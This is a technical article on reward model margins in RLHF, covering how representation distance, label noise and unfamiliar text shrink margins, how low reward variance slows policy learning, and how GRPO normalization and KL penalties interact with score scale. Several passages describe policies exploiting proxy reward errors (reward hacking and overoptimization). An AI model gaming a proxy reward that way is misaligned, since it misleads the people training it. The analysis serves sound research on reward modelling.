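A working program and a copy with one logical error differ by only a few characters. The margin between them can't exceed ‖*w*‖ times the distance between their representations, so it is limited if the representations are close. Xie and colleagues show that a short distance also weakens the training that would widen the margin.

Their argument concerns the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss, which determines how far one pair moves the model's parameters. For a pair with margin *m*, the part of the gradient that belongs to the output weights has a length of exactly

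(1 − σ(*m*)) × ‖*h*₁ − *h*₂‖.

The first factor is the prediction error, which ought to govern the update. The second is the representation distance. The rest of the network adds a part that the researchers can only bound. They assume that responses with similar representations also react similarly to a change in the network's parameters, with a constant *L* that limits how much the reactions can differ per unit of distance. The whole gradient then has a length of at most

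(1 − σ(*m*)) × *k* × ‖*h*₁ − *h*₂‖, where *k* = √(1 + *L*²‖*w*‖²).

Suppose a model scores both responses equally in each of two pairs, so the prediction error is one half for both pairs. The representations are 10 units apart in the distant pair and 1 unit apart in the close pair, so the gradient for the output weights has length 5 for the distant pair and 0.5 for the close one. A plain gradient step moves the weights along *h*₁ − *h*₂, which widens a pair's own margin in proportion to the square of the distance. The distant pair's margin therefore grows 100 times as much as the close pair's.

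Because the formula for the whole network is only an upper limit, Xie and colleagues also measured the gradients. They grouped pairs by margin, so that the prediction error was nearly constant within each group, and found that the gradients still grew with distance. Among RewardBench's four categories, reasoning pairs had the smallest gradients and distances. Safety pairs, in which one response may refuse a request that the other fulfils, were much further apart.

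The proposed correction, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by the running average distance divided by that pair's own distance. This gives close pairs more weight and distant pairs less, while keeping the average weight near 1. The researchers trained reward models of 2 and 3 billion parameters on two datasets of 80,000 pairs each. In all four combinations of model and dataset, average accuracy on RewardBench rose by 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points, and accuracy on reasoning rose by 3.3 to 7.6 points. Accuracy fell in some other categories. In one combination, for example, chat accuracy fell from 86.0% to 83.8%.

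The pairs that only the corrected model got right tended to have small distances, as the explanation predicts. The corrected model also chose responses with higher gold scores in best-of-n, with up to 402 responses per prompt. The running average was essential because the scale of the representations drifts during training. Without it, one model's average accuracy fell to 67.8%, below the 72.3% of the ordinary loss. These are small models, and the accuracy gains don't establish that the margins on close pairs also widened.

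A developer can obtain the distances while scoring the pairs, with almost no extra computation. To compare two reward models, the developer can divide each distance by that model's average on a fixed set of pairs, group the pairs by distance, and compare margins within each group. If margins within each group are unchanged and only the share of close pairs has risen, the change in distance explains the smaller margins. A tiny margin is appropriate between two correct paraphrases, but it is a defect between a working program and a broken copy. The developer can check for this defect by measuring margins on correct answers paired with copies that contain one decisive error.

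### Noisy or divided labels

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses simulated labellers that show how noise shrinks margins. These labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model, but they divide the difference in quality by a temperature before choosing. Doubling the temperature has the same effect as halving every difference, so labellers who chose correctly 90% of the time on some pair would then choose correctly 75% of the time. A reward model fitted to enough of these noisier labels would learn the right order, but with margins half as large.

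Random labeling errors shrink wide margins the most, whereas general indecision shrinks all margins alike. If one label in ten records the wrong choice, however easy the pair, the best-fitting margin can't exceed log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2. A margin that would have been 1 becomes 0.78, and one that would have been 4 becomes 2.05.

General indecision is hard to distinguish from stronger regularization because both shrink every margin without changing the order. The best multiplier on held-out labels from the new batch can separate them. If the model has fitted noisy labels well, its margins already match the noise, so the best multiplier is about 1 on those labels and above 1 only on cleaner ones. If the model is over-regularized, the best multiplier is above 1 even on the new batch. A more direct check is to relabel a few hundred training pairs from the old and new batches and compare how often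 the new labels agree with the recorded ones.

Labellers may also disagree because they want different things. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models don't reliably give these pairs the small margins they should have. Labellers had conflicting preferences on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, a dataset of helpfulness ratings. The researchers tested whether small margins identified the pairs with the sharpest conflicts. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random contested pair above a random uncontested one. Every standard reward model scored between 0.40 and 0.49, where guessing would score 0.5, including those trained on each labeller's choice instead of the majority vote.

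On HelpSteer2, one model's average margin was 1.57 where labellers agreed on a winner, 1.22 where they disagreed, and 0.86 where they agreed on a tie. A small margin is therefore a better sign of a tie than of a dispute. Most disputes weren't mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found that different preferences about answer length contributed to 38% of the disputes they examined in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. More careful labelling won't remove that kind of disagreement. Asking the same people again after a few weeks helps to distinguish carelessness from differences in taste, because careless choices are more likely to change than settled preferences.

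### Responses unlike the training data

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, ran an early test of how unfamiliar text affects a reward model's accuracy and confidence. They took an OpenAssistant reward model and English texts with pairs of summaries that people had compared, then machine-translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, German and Spanish.

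| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Unfamiliar responses hurt the model's performance far more than unfamiliar prompts did. They raised calibration error because the model's confidence fell less than its accuracy.

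The researchers then inserted, deleted or replaced words at random, with increasing probability, to make the text gradually less familiar. When they altered only a few words in the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence. Confidence dropped sharply only under heavy alteration, and by then it matched accuracy better than it had on the original text. Since confidence here depends only on the gap between the two scores, margins stayed wide after the reward model had begun making more mistakes. The translated responses behaved like text with about a 15% chance of alteration per word, which is in the range where margins stayed wide as accuracy fell.

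LeVine and colleagues don't claim that random words represent any real shift. The original preference may no longer hold when the text is heavily altered. They tested only one reward model, which is now several generations old.

*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same lag in much larger models of a different kind. The study tested 25 decision models, which assign a probability to each option of a question, on the same items in English and 13 other languages. On average, accuracy was 3.5 percentage points lower outside English, but confidence was only 1.8 points lower. In Tamil, accuracy was 7.8 points lower and confidence 5.0 points lower. A confidence threshold that gave 95% accuracy in English gave 90% in Tamil.

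Rescaling confidence with a separate temperature for each language, fitted on 500 items, lowered the calibration error from 4.1% to 2.9%. But rescaling can't fix how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which also got worse, with AUROC falling from 0.895 in English to 0.853 in Tamil.

Recent tests of reward models mostly report accuracy, and the drops vary widely. *reWordBench* (2025) altered inputs in ways that preserved their meaning or the correct ranking, and some leading reward models' accuracy fell significantly below chance. *DocReward* (2025), which scores the structure and style of documents, lost only 4.8 points on unseen domains and 4.4 on other languages. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), Le, Cao and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on labels from weaker models. Many did well on held-out pairs from the same dataset but gained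 little on other datasets about the same broad quality, such as helpfulness.

Le and colleagues suspect that training shifts the representations towards features specific to one dataset. Penalizing this drift often helped. In one case, it raised the stronger model's lead over its weaker teacher on an unseen dataset from 0.6 to 4.4 points. In another, the stronger model still did worse than its teacher.

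During policy training, the policy itself produces the text that is unfamiliar to the reward model. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) measured a reward model's agreement with the gold reward on pairs from the current policy. In a simple two-dimensional problem, agreement was high at first and fell quickly as the policy changed. The paper's remedy retrains the reward model on the original labels, giving more weight to responses that the current policy is likely to write, and measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a summarization experiment, the full method raised the win rate against reference summaries from 59.6% to 71.7%, but changing only the KL penalty raised it to 67.5%. Each figure comes from a single run.

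Rewards can stay calibrated as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compared rewards with an answer key on 25,600 answers that a policy generated during training. The calibration error was 7.4%, compared with 14.1% for a conventional judge built on the same model, and the average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. Each reward was the probability that a single answer was correct, so the result doesn't directly apply to margins between open-ended responses.

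A clean test keeps the correct ranking fixed and changes only how familiar the text is. M-RewardBench, a human translation of RewardBench into 22 languages, provides suitable pairs, and *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) used it to study how four reward models' scores shift between languages. When Du and colleagues compared human and language-model translations of the same items, the models did better on the language-model translations in all 23 comparisons, so a machine-translated test would understate the effect of unfamiliar text.

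The level of the scores can also hint at the cause when fresh pairs have no labels. LeVine and colleagues combined the two scores in a pair as −log(e^*r*₁ + e^*r*₂), which is high when both are low. This measure detected translated responses with an AUROC of 0.73, and it detected altered words better than the gap between the scores did. The signal is modest and works only within one reward model because the zero point of the scores is arbitrary.

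Disagreement between reward models helps decide which pairs need labels. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* compared ten reward models two at a time, found the response pairs on which they disagreed most, and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge those pairs. Agreement with Claude's judgments ranged from 24.9% to 91.6% across the reward models, and their ranking differed substantially from the one on RewardBench 2, a fixed benchmark. A developer can run the same search with the old and new versions of a reward model.

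### From pattern to cause

| Cause | New reward model on old pairs | Old reward model on fresh on-policy pairs | Test that isolates the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller score scale | All margins shrink by one factor | No change | One multiplier restores the held-out loss, and the new labels are no noisier |
| Responses closer in quality | No change | Margins shrink | Raters call most near-zero pairs ties and prefer the new policy to the old one |
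| Close representations | Margins shrink if the new model separates the responses less | Margins shrink if the policy writes near-copies | Margins stay small on pairs with one decisive error |
| Noisy labels | Margins shrink, the widest most if errors are random | No change | The best multiplier is near 1 on the new labels and above 1 on clean ones |
| Divided labels | Often little change | Often little change | Several people label each pair, and their choices stay the same when asked again |
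| Unfamiliar responses | No change | Margins shrink late, after accuracy has fallen | Accuracy drops even on fresh pairs with wide gaps |

Suppose a team retrained its reward model on new labels while its policy kept training. Over six weeks, the average reward gap between two of the policy's responses to the same prompt fell from 1.6 to 0.6. The old and new reward models both have 76% accuracy on a fixed set of 2,000 labelled pairs.

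**Rescale.** The team fits a multiplier for each reward model on half of the fixed pairs and gets 1.00 for the old model and 1.25 for the new one. After rescaling, the loss on the other half is 0.50 for both, so the new scores are smaller but just as informative. In common units, the average gap has fallen from 1.6 to 0.75. The change of scale alone would have reduced the raw gap only to 1.28.

The team uses the new reward model to rescore the old response pairs, which originally had an average gap of 1.6. The average gap is now 1.28, and all five percentiles have fallen by about a fifth, which confirms the change of scale. On held-out pairs from the new batch of labels, the best multiplier is again about 1.25, which suggests regularization rather than noisy labels. The team finds in the training log that someone had raised the weight decay.

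Both reward models score 4,000 fresh on-policy pairs. In common units, the average gap is 0.78 under the old model and 0.75 under the new one. Since the old model hasn't changed, the margins must have shrunk because the responses changed.

Three people judge 300 fresh pairs with gaps below 0.2, 200 from general conversation and 100 from coding. *CAMEL* (2026) found that the errors of six language models used as judges clustered where their confidence was low, which is a reason to concentrate on small gaps. The team also has 100 pairs with wide gaps labelled, and the reward model agrees with the majority on 91 of them, about as many as before. This shows no sign of a large failure on unfamiliar responses, though a sample of 100 could miss a decline of a few points.

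On the conversation pairs, the raters call 140 of the 200 a tie, and in a separate comparison they prefer the new policy's answers to the old policy's on 64% of prompts. The small margins there are mostly appropriate, because the policy has improved. On the coding pairs, 58 of the 100 have a clear winner because one program passes its tests and the other fails. The reward model ranks only 31 of those 58 correctly, little better than chance. In most of the 58, the two programs differ by a line or two, and their representations are among the closest in the sample. The fixed benchmark contained few such pairs, so the reward model's accuracy on it never moved. The team can compensate for the weight decay by adjusting the KL penalty, but fixing the coding failure requires a better reward model.

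## Small margins and slow policy learning

A policy can learn slowly from a reward model that ranks its responses correctly but gives them nearly equal scores. Reward variance measures how far apart those scores are, and it can be low even when the margins on a benchmark are wide.

### Reward variance

For a single prompt *x*, the reward variance is

Var = E[(*r*(*x*, *y*) − μ)²],

where *y* is a response drawn from the policy, μ is the policy's mean score on that prompt, and E denotes an average over draws. The rule that this equals half the average squared gap between two responses takes only a few steps to prove. Draw two responses independently and write their gap as a difference of deviations, *r*₁ − *r*₂ = (*r*₁ − μ) − (*r*₂ − μ). Squaring this gives the two squared deviations minus twice their product. Each squared deviation averages to the variance, and the product averages to zero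 because the draws are independent. The average squared gap is therefore 2 Var.

The margin on a labelled benchmark pair differs from reward variance. The margin's sign depends on the label, and its size depends on two preselected responses. Reward variance doesn't use labels, so a reward model that ranked every pair backwards could have the same variance as one that ranked every pair correctly. Variance also weights each response by how often the policy writes it. Suppose a reward model scores a correct proof 3 points above a common wrong answer. The margin on that pair is 3 regardless of the policy. If the policy writes the proof half the time and the wrong answer otherwise, the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 3², or 2.25. If it writes the proof once in a thousand attempts, the variance is about 0.009.

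Reward margin and reward variance are directly related only on pairs drawn at random from the policy, where the average squared margin is twice the variance. The plain average margin can still be close to zero if the reward model makes many errors, because negative margins cancel positive ones unless they are squared.

### Why small gaps flatten the objective

Leaving the KL penalty aside, policy-gradient training changes the policy's parameters in the direction that raises its average score fastest. For one prompt, that direction is

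gradient = E[(*r*(*x*, *y*) − μ) × ∇ log π(*y* | *x*)],

where π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the policy writes *y*, and ∇ log π(*y* | *x*) is the change in the parameters that makes *y* more probable. Each response contributes in proportion to the distance of its score from the mean. When all the scores are close to the mean, all the contributions are small. When the scores are identical, the gradient is zero, whether the responses are all excellent or all terrible.

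The simplest case has two possible responses. If the policy produces the better one with probability *p*, and training adjusts the log-odds of producing it, the slope of the average score with respect to those log-odds is *p*(1 − *p*) times the gap between the two responses' scores.

| Probability of the better response | Score gap | Reward variance | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
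| 50% | 0.1 | 0.0025 | 0.025 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The reward margin is ten times as large in the last row as in the second, but the slope is 25 times smaller because the policy hardly ever writes the better response. The variances in those two rows differ only by a factor of 2.5, so variance doesn't determine the slope. It does set an upper limit, because the slope can't exceed the square root of the variance.

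Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved a limit of this kind for language models in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*. The length of the gradient for a prompt is at most 6 × *L* × *J* × (standard deviation)^(2/3), where *L* is the length of the response and *J* measures how sensitive the network's outputs are to changes in its parameters. The same limit holds for PPO at the start of each round of updates.

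They also looked for the problem in GRUE, a benchmark of text-generation tasks, using the small language models GPT-2 and T5. In three of its seven datasets, many prompts had almost no spread in reward although the average reward was poor, and reinforcement learning did little for those prompts. Raising the learning rate didn't adequately fix the problem. A short phase of supervised fine-tuning on example answers worked better, because its gradient doesn't vanish when the policy's own responses all score alike. On some datasets, reinforcement learning after fine-tuning on only 1% of the prompts reached 96% of the reward it reached after fine-tuning on all of them.

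These experiments used Adam, the standard optimizer, which rescales the gradient of each batch as a whole. Prompts with low variance therefore still contribute little compared with prompts with high variance. If the margins shrink equally on every prompt, Adam should undo most of the change, apart from its effect on the KL penalty.

### Limits on the speed of learning

Razin and colleagues show that when the variance is low, the gradient starts small and can't grow quickly. A small initial gradient alone wouldn't prove that the whole run will be slow, but low variance also limits how fast the variance itself can grow. The parameters therefore stay near their starting values for a long time, so the policy's average reward barely changes, whichever reward is used to measure it.

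Their first theorem puts a number on this. The time the policy needs to gain *g* in average reward is at least

*C* × (average reward variance)^(−1/3),

where *C* = min{1 − e^(−*g*/9), 1 − e^(−7/(3λ))} / (8*L*²*J*²). The average covers all training prompts under the initial policy, λ is the weight of the KL penalty, and *J* is now the largest value that the network's sensitivity reaches during that time. The result holds for ordinary language models that write one token at a time, and for gains in gold reward as well as proxy reward. It assumes that scores lie between −1 and 1, that training uses exact gradients instead of estimates from samples, and that each step is infinitely small.

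Suppose every score is multiplied by 0.4. The variance is then multiplied by 0.4², or 0.16. With the other terms held fixed, the minimum time rises by a factor of 0.16^(−1/3), or about 1.8. The real delay can be longer. Without a KL penalty or an optimizer that rescales gradients, for example, every gradient is multiplied by 0.4, so the policy follows the same path at 0.4 times the speed and takes 2.5 times as long.

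The second theorem, on accuracy, uses a simplified "tabular" policy, which has a separate adjustable number for every possible response to every prompt. For any such policy and any achievable gain, there are perfectly accurate reward models that take arbitrarily long to produce that gain, and there are reward models that misrank almost every pair but produce it quickly.

The slow model ranks responses correctly, but all its scores lie within an interval of width 1/*T*. With a single training prompt, the policy then needs at least 2(1 − e^(−*g*/2))*T* units of time to achieve a gain of *g*. For a gain of 0.2, that is about 19 units if the scores span 0.01 and 190 if they span 0.001. The fast model gives one good response a score of 1 and everything else a score near 0, in almost any order. Learning speed with this model depends mainly on how often the policy already writes that response, provided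 the KL penalty is not too heavy.

The theorem proves that such reward models exist, but not that they are common. Razin and colleagues note that fast and slow reward models exist at almost every level of accuracy, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer an inaccurate one. It also describes the early part of training, before a policy has had time to exploit an inaccurate model's errors.

According to the third theorem, again for tabular policies, the best reward model depends on the policy. For example, given two good responses, A and B, one reward model might score A at 1 and everything else at −1, while another does the same for B. A policy that often produces A but almost never B learns quickly from the first model and arbitrarily slowly from the second. The result is reversed for a policy that often produces B but almost never A, even if both policies start with the same average gold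 reward. No figure from a fixed benchmark, whether accuracy or average margin, can show this dependence on the policy.

### A perfectly accurate reward model that taught slowly

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters, after supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 AlpacaFarm examples. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold reward. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset with 41,419 usable training examples. The researchers used 80% of these to train reward models, labeling the preferred response in each pair according to ArmoRM, and kept the other 8,284 for training the policy.

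Five reward models differed only in the share of their training pairs that came from the policy. The sixth was a compressed copy of the gold reward that preserved every ranking within a prompt, and the seventh was the gold reward. The variances below use the common scale described earlier, on which each model's pooled scores have a standard deviation of 1.

| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
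|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% on-policy pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% on-policy pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The total variance on this scale is 1, so each variance in the table is roughly the share of a model's variance that lies within prompts. The gold reward's figure is low because about three-quarters of its variance lies between prompts, which doesn't help in choosing between responses to the same prompt.

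The researchers trained the policies for six epochs, which covered all the prompts three times, and ran each setting three times. They used RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each response's score with the average score of the other responses to the same prompt. With two responses per prompt, as here, RLOO pushes the higher-scoring response up and the lower-scoring one down by the size of the gap between their scores, apart from the KL penalty.

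The policy trained on the compressed gold reward improved in gold reward significantly more slowly than policies trained on less accurate models. Over the first couple of epochs, training on a learned proxy raised the gold reward more than training on even the uncompressed gold reward did. But with longer training on a proxy, the gold reward levelled off sooner, and it could fall as the policy exploited the proxy's errors.

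The compressed copy slowed the policy's learning but didn't misdirect it. At a given level of gold reward, policies trained on perfectly accurate models had a lower KL divergence from the initial policy than those trained on less accurate models.

The compressed copy and the gold reward are the closest match to a reward model whose margins have shrunk while its accuracy has held. Both have an accuracy of 100%, but the variance is 0.111 for the copy and 0.256 for the gold reward. However, the compression factor of 0.001 applied to only half of the prompts. If the two halves were otherwise similar, the variance was about 0.22 on the uncompressed half and practically zero on the other. The policy received a fairly normal signal on half of its prompts and almost none on the rest. The result resembles a reward model that has stopped separating answers to coding questions more than one whose scores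 have all become 60% smaller. Changing the share of compressed prompts and the compression factor did not significantly alter the trends.

### How well variance predicts progress

After one epoch, a reward model's variance had a correlation of 0.982 with the policy's gain in proxy reward and 0.834 with its gain in gold reward. Accuracy alone correlated negatively with the gain in gold reward (−0.283 for on-policy pairs and −0.507 for off-policy pairs), partly because the comparison included the perfectly accurate model that made the policy learn slowly. The average of variance and accuracy best predicted gold reward, with a correlation of 0.940.

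These correlations rest on only six reward models, and four repeats with a 1-billion-parameter policy gave weaker results for gold reward.

| Experiment | Variance and proxy gain | Variance and gold gain | Variance plus accuracy, and gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.982 | 0.834 | 0.940 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.941 | 0.409 | 0.892 |
| Pythia-1B, equal average variance | 0.936 | 0.279 | 0.808 |
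| Pythia-1B, different gold reward | 0.887 | 0.391 | 0.732 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.662 | 0.259 | 0.286 |

Variance predicts how fast the proxy reward rises much more reliably than how fast the gold reward rises. The correlation in the last row is weakest partly because the five trained reward models had almost the same variance there, between 0.685 and 0.755.

The third row is relevant to a uniform shrink in scores. It comes from the repeat that normalized scores by their spread within a prompt, which divided each model's scores by a single number so that all the models had the same average variance. The time limit in the first theorem then no longer separates the models if its other terms are equal. But the variances from the original scale still predicted the gain in proxy reward almost as well as before, so something other than the overall size of the scores must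 explain it. Uneven variance across prompts is one possible explanation, since dividing all of a model's scores by the same number can't restore the signal on the compressed half of the prompts.

Multiplying the scores by a number greater than 1 didn't change the trends in preliminary trials either. Razin and colleagues point out that a gradient estimated from a few responses may be mostly noise when the variance is low, and that larger scores amplify the noise along with the signal. They suggest combining any rescaling with more responses per prompt.

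### High variance with low accuracy

A second set of experiments used four public reward models and trained each policy for two epochs. The results for Pythia-2.8B, this time fine-tuned on UltraFeedback, show that high variance is not enough.

| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Proxy gain | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 0.419 | 72.0% | 0.331 | 0.140 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.518 | 73.5% | 0.288 | 0.167 |
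| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 0.527 | 74.1% | 0.384 | 0.131 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.540 | 64.3% | 0.583 | 0.094 |

RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance and the lowest on-policy accuracy. It produced by far the largest gain in proxy reward and the smallest gain in gold reward. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B is an exception to the link between variance and proxy gain, since it had a higher variance than GRM-Gemma-2-2B but produced a smaller proxy gain.

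The harm from RM-Gemma-2B depended on the policy. It was clear for both Pythia models, but for policies based on Llama 3.2, another family of open models, the gold gain under RM-Gemma-2B was usually close to the gains under the other reward models. The best reward model also changed from policy to policy, as the third theorem predicts. RM-Tulu-V2-8B scored 74.5 on RewardBench, compared with 90.9 for GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, but it gave the fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter Llama model a larger gold gain (0.320 against 0.278). Accuracy also doesn't distinguish errors that harm a policy from errors that help it, a distinction that *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) develops.

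### When the KL penalty stays the same

*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) proves that multiplying both the reward and the penalty weight λ by the same positive number leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Multiplying only the reward by 0.4 therefore has the same effect on the optimal policy as multiplying only λ by 2.5. With λ at 0.05, the value Razin and colleagues used, the optimal policy would be the same as with the original reward and a λ of 0.125. Lowering λ to 0.02 restores the original optimum.

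The effect can be abrupt for good answers that the policy rarely writes. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that a rare response overtakes a common one only if its reward advantage, divided by λ, exceeds its initial log-probability disadvantage. Suppose a better answer starts out 100 times less likely than the usual one. With λ at 0.05, its score must be higher by more than 0.05 × log 100, or 0.23. If the gap is 0.30, the optimal policy writes the better answer four times as often as the usual one. If the gap shrinks to 0.12, the better answer remains nine times less likely, although the reward model still ranks the two correctly.

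How much this hurts the policy depends on how far the policy should have moved. In Gao and colleagues' PPO experiments, the gold reward depended only on the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, regardless of the strength of the KL penalty. A stronger penalty made the gold reward level off earlier, much as stopping the run sooner would. If smaller margins act like a stronger penalty, they should hurt a policy that would have stopped before its best point and help one that would have gone past it.

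### When the algorithm normalizes the scores

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Multiplying all the scores by 0.4 also multiplies the standard deviation by 0.4, so the result doesn't change. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with only two responses per group, the division preserves only the sign of the gap between their scores.

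*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports this cancellation in language models trained as agents. Its experiments added an extra reward for each step and varied the weight of that reward over a tenfold range. The largest normalized scores were about 7 to 9 in every run, with no trend as the weight changed, and training collapsed every time. Lowering the weight of the harmful reward did not prevent the collapse, because normalization restored the reward to full size.

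Razin and colleagues' slow reward model multiplied each prompt's scores by a single number, so the same division would have undone nearly all of the compression. Their finding about that model therefore applies more to RLOO and similar methods than to GRPO. If the KL penalty is a separate term that the algorithm doesn't normalize, a uniform shrink in rewards also leaves the balance between reward and penalty unchanged in GRPO.

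Normalization creates a different problem when real differences shrink but noise in the scores doesn't. Suppose the responses to a prompt differ in quality with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. Noise then accounts for 4% of the variance in the scores. If the standard deviation of quality shrinks to 0.1 and that of the errors stays the same, noise accounts for 80%. This prompt would have little influence on the policy without normalization, but normalization gives it as much influence as any other prompt, and most of that influence comes from noise.

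*RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of language-model agents, proves that the minimum noise in GRPO's gradient estimate for a prompt is inversely proportional to the reward variance, other things being equal. Halving the typical score gap therefore quadruples that minimum. The minimum is also inversely proportional to the number of responses, so using four times as many would cancel the increase.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested leaving out the division. With a Bradley-Terry reward, this raised win rates on two benchmarks of answer quality, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, and made the policy's responses more varied. It had little effect when rewards were sparse and noise-free. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes the same amplification in image generation, where reward models often give similar pictures nearly identical scores. The policy optimized for those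 tiny differences and exploited flaws in the reward model, a failure the paper calls "illusory advantage".

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) supports keeping the division by showing that it acts as an adaptive step size, larger on prompts where rewards vary little and smaller where they vary a lot. This is useful when small differences are real, as they are when a program marks answers right or wrong. Scores from a learned reward model are noisier, so the evidence favors omitting the division when the spread of scores in many groups is close to the reward model's own error.

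*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares three algorithms that handle the group's standard deviation differently. Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so smaller gaps produce smaller updates. DAPO changes which groups contribute to training. A developer who sees margins shrink needs to know which rule the training code applies, since the same scores can lead to weaker updates under one and noisier updates under another.

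When all the scores in a group are identical, every normalized score is zero, so rescaling can't help. In *PAPO* (2026), which trained a 7-billion-parameter model with rewards of 0 or 1, the share of responses with no training signal rose from about 40% to 69% during training, and progress stalled at about the same time. A reward model that gives continuous scores rarely produces exact ties, but rounding can create them. Some training methods select prompts by their reward variance. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) describes earlier methods that drop prompts the policy nearly always passes or fails, or that sample prompts in proportion to their variance. This saves computation, but it can also remove prompts on which the reward model has wrongly stopped distinguishing good answers from bad.

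### When the system only picks the best response

Best-of-n ignores the size of the gaps between scores, so Razin and colleagues' compressed reward model would pick the same response as the gold reward from any set of candidates, even though it taught a policy slowly. To check whether a new reward model ranks responses differently or only scores them closer together, a developer can compare the winners that the old and new models pick from a saved set of the policy's responses. If the winners match, the smaller margins haven't changed best-of-n's choices there, but policy-gradient training on the new scores may still be slower.

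## Margins and reward overoptimization

A policy that learns quickly can still end up worse if it overoptimizes the proxy reward. The main experiments on this failure did not record margins during training, so they can't show directly whether shrinking margins are an early sign of it. They do show what determines when the gold reward peaks, and a simple model of signal and noise relates that peak to margins.

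### The founding experiment

Gao and colleagues optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters and tracked its score under the 6-billion-parameter gold model. They plotted the gold reward against *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original one. For best-of-n, the gain in gold reward followed

gain = *d*(α − β*d*),

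and for PPO it followed

gain = *d*(α − β log *d*).

In both formulas, α determines how quickly the true reward rises at first, and β determines how soon the proxy's errors outweigh that gain. The researchers fitted α and β separately for each method.

The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at *d* = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the position of the peak.) With invented values of α = 0.8 and β = 0.16, the peak comes at *d* = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 responses. The gain there is 1.0. Using 60,000 responses raises the KL divergence to 10 and lowers the gain to 0.93. Increasing β by 25%, to 0.20, moves the peak to about 150 responses and lowers the peak gain to 0.8, so the best n falls by about nine-tenths but the best gain by only a fifth.

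The PPO curve peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is β times that distance. The formula can't be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives Gao and colleagues tried predicted the later part of the curve less well. The best-of-n formula passed a stricter test, because they chose it using data up to n = 1,000 and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

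PPO used much more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, so a safe KL budget for one method is a poor guide to a safe budget for the other. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training comparisons also helped. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller policy because it started better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

One of the paper's examples shows what happens past the peak. The prompt was a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? With 10 responses to choose from, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100 responses it picked a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. On that pair the proxy's margin was −0.66, a wide gap in the wrong direction. (With 30,000 responses it found a passable answer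 about potholes, so single prompts are much less regular than the average.)

### What equal loss can and cannot predict

In a small part of this experiment, Gao and colleagues tested their suspicion that two reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust to optimization, regardless of model size or the amount of training data. This is the part most relevant to margins, because the Bradley-Terry loss, unlike accuracy, depends on the size of the margins. They compared the validation loss of many proxy reward models with the gold reward after best-of-1,000 sampling and found weak evidence for the idea.

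A separate result supports the same conclusion. With 2,000 comparisons, the average loss was 0.686, hardly better than the 0.693 of a model that scores everything equally. Four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss only to 0.684 and did not improve the gold score. One pass over 8,000 comparisons lowered it to 0.655 and substantially improved the gold score.

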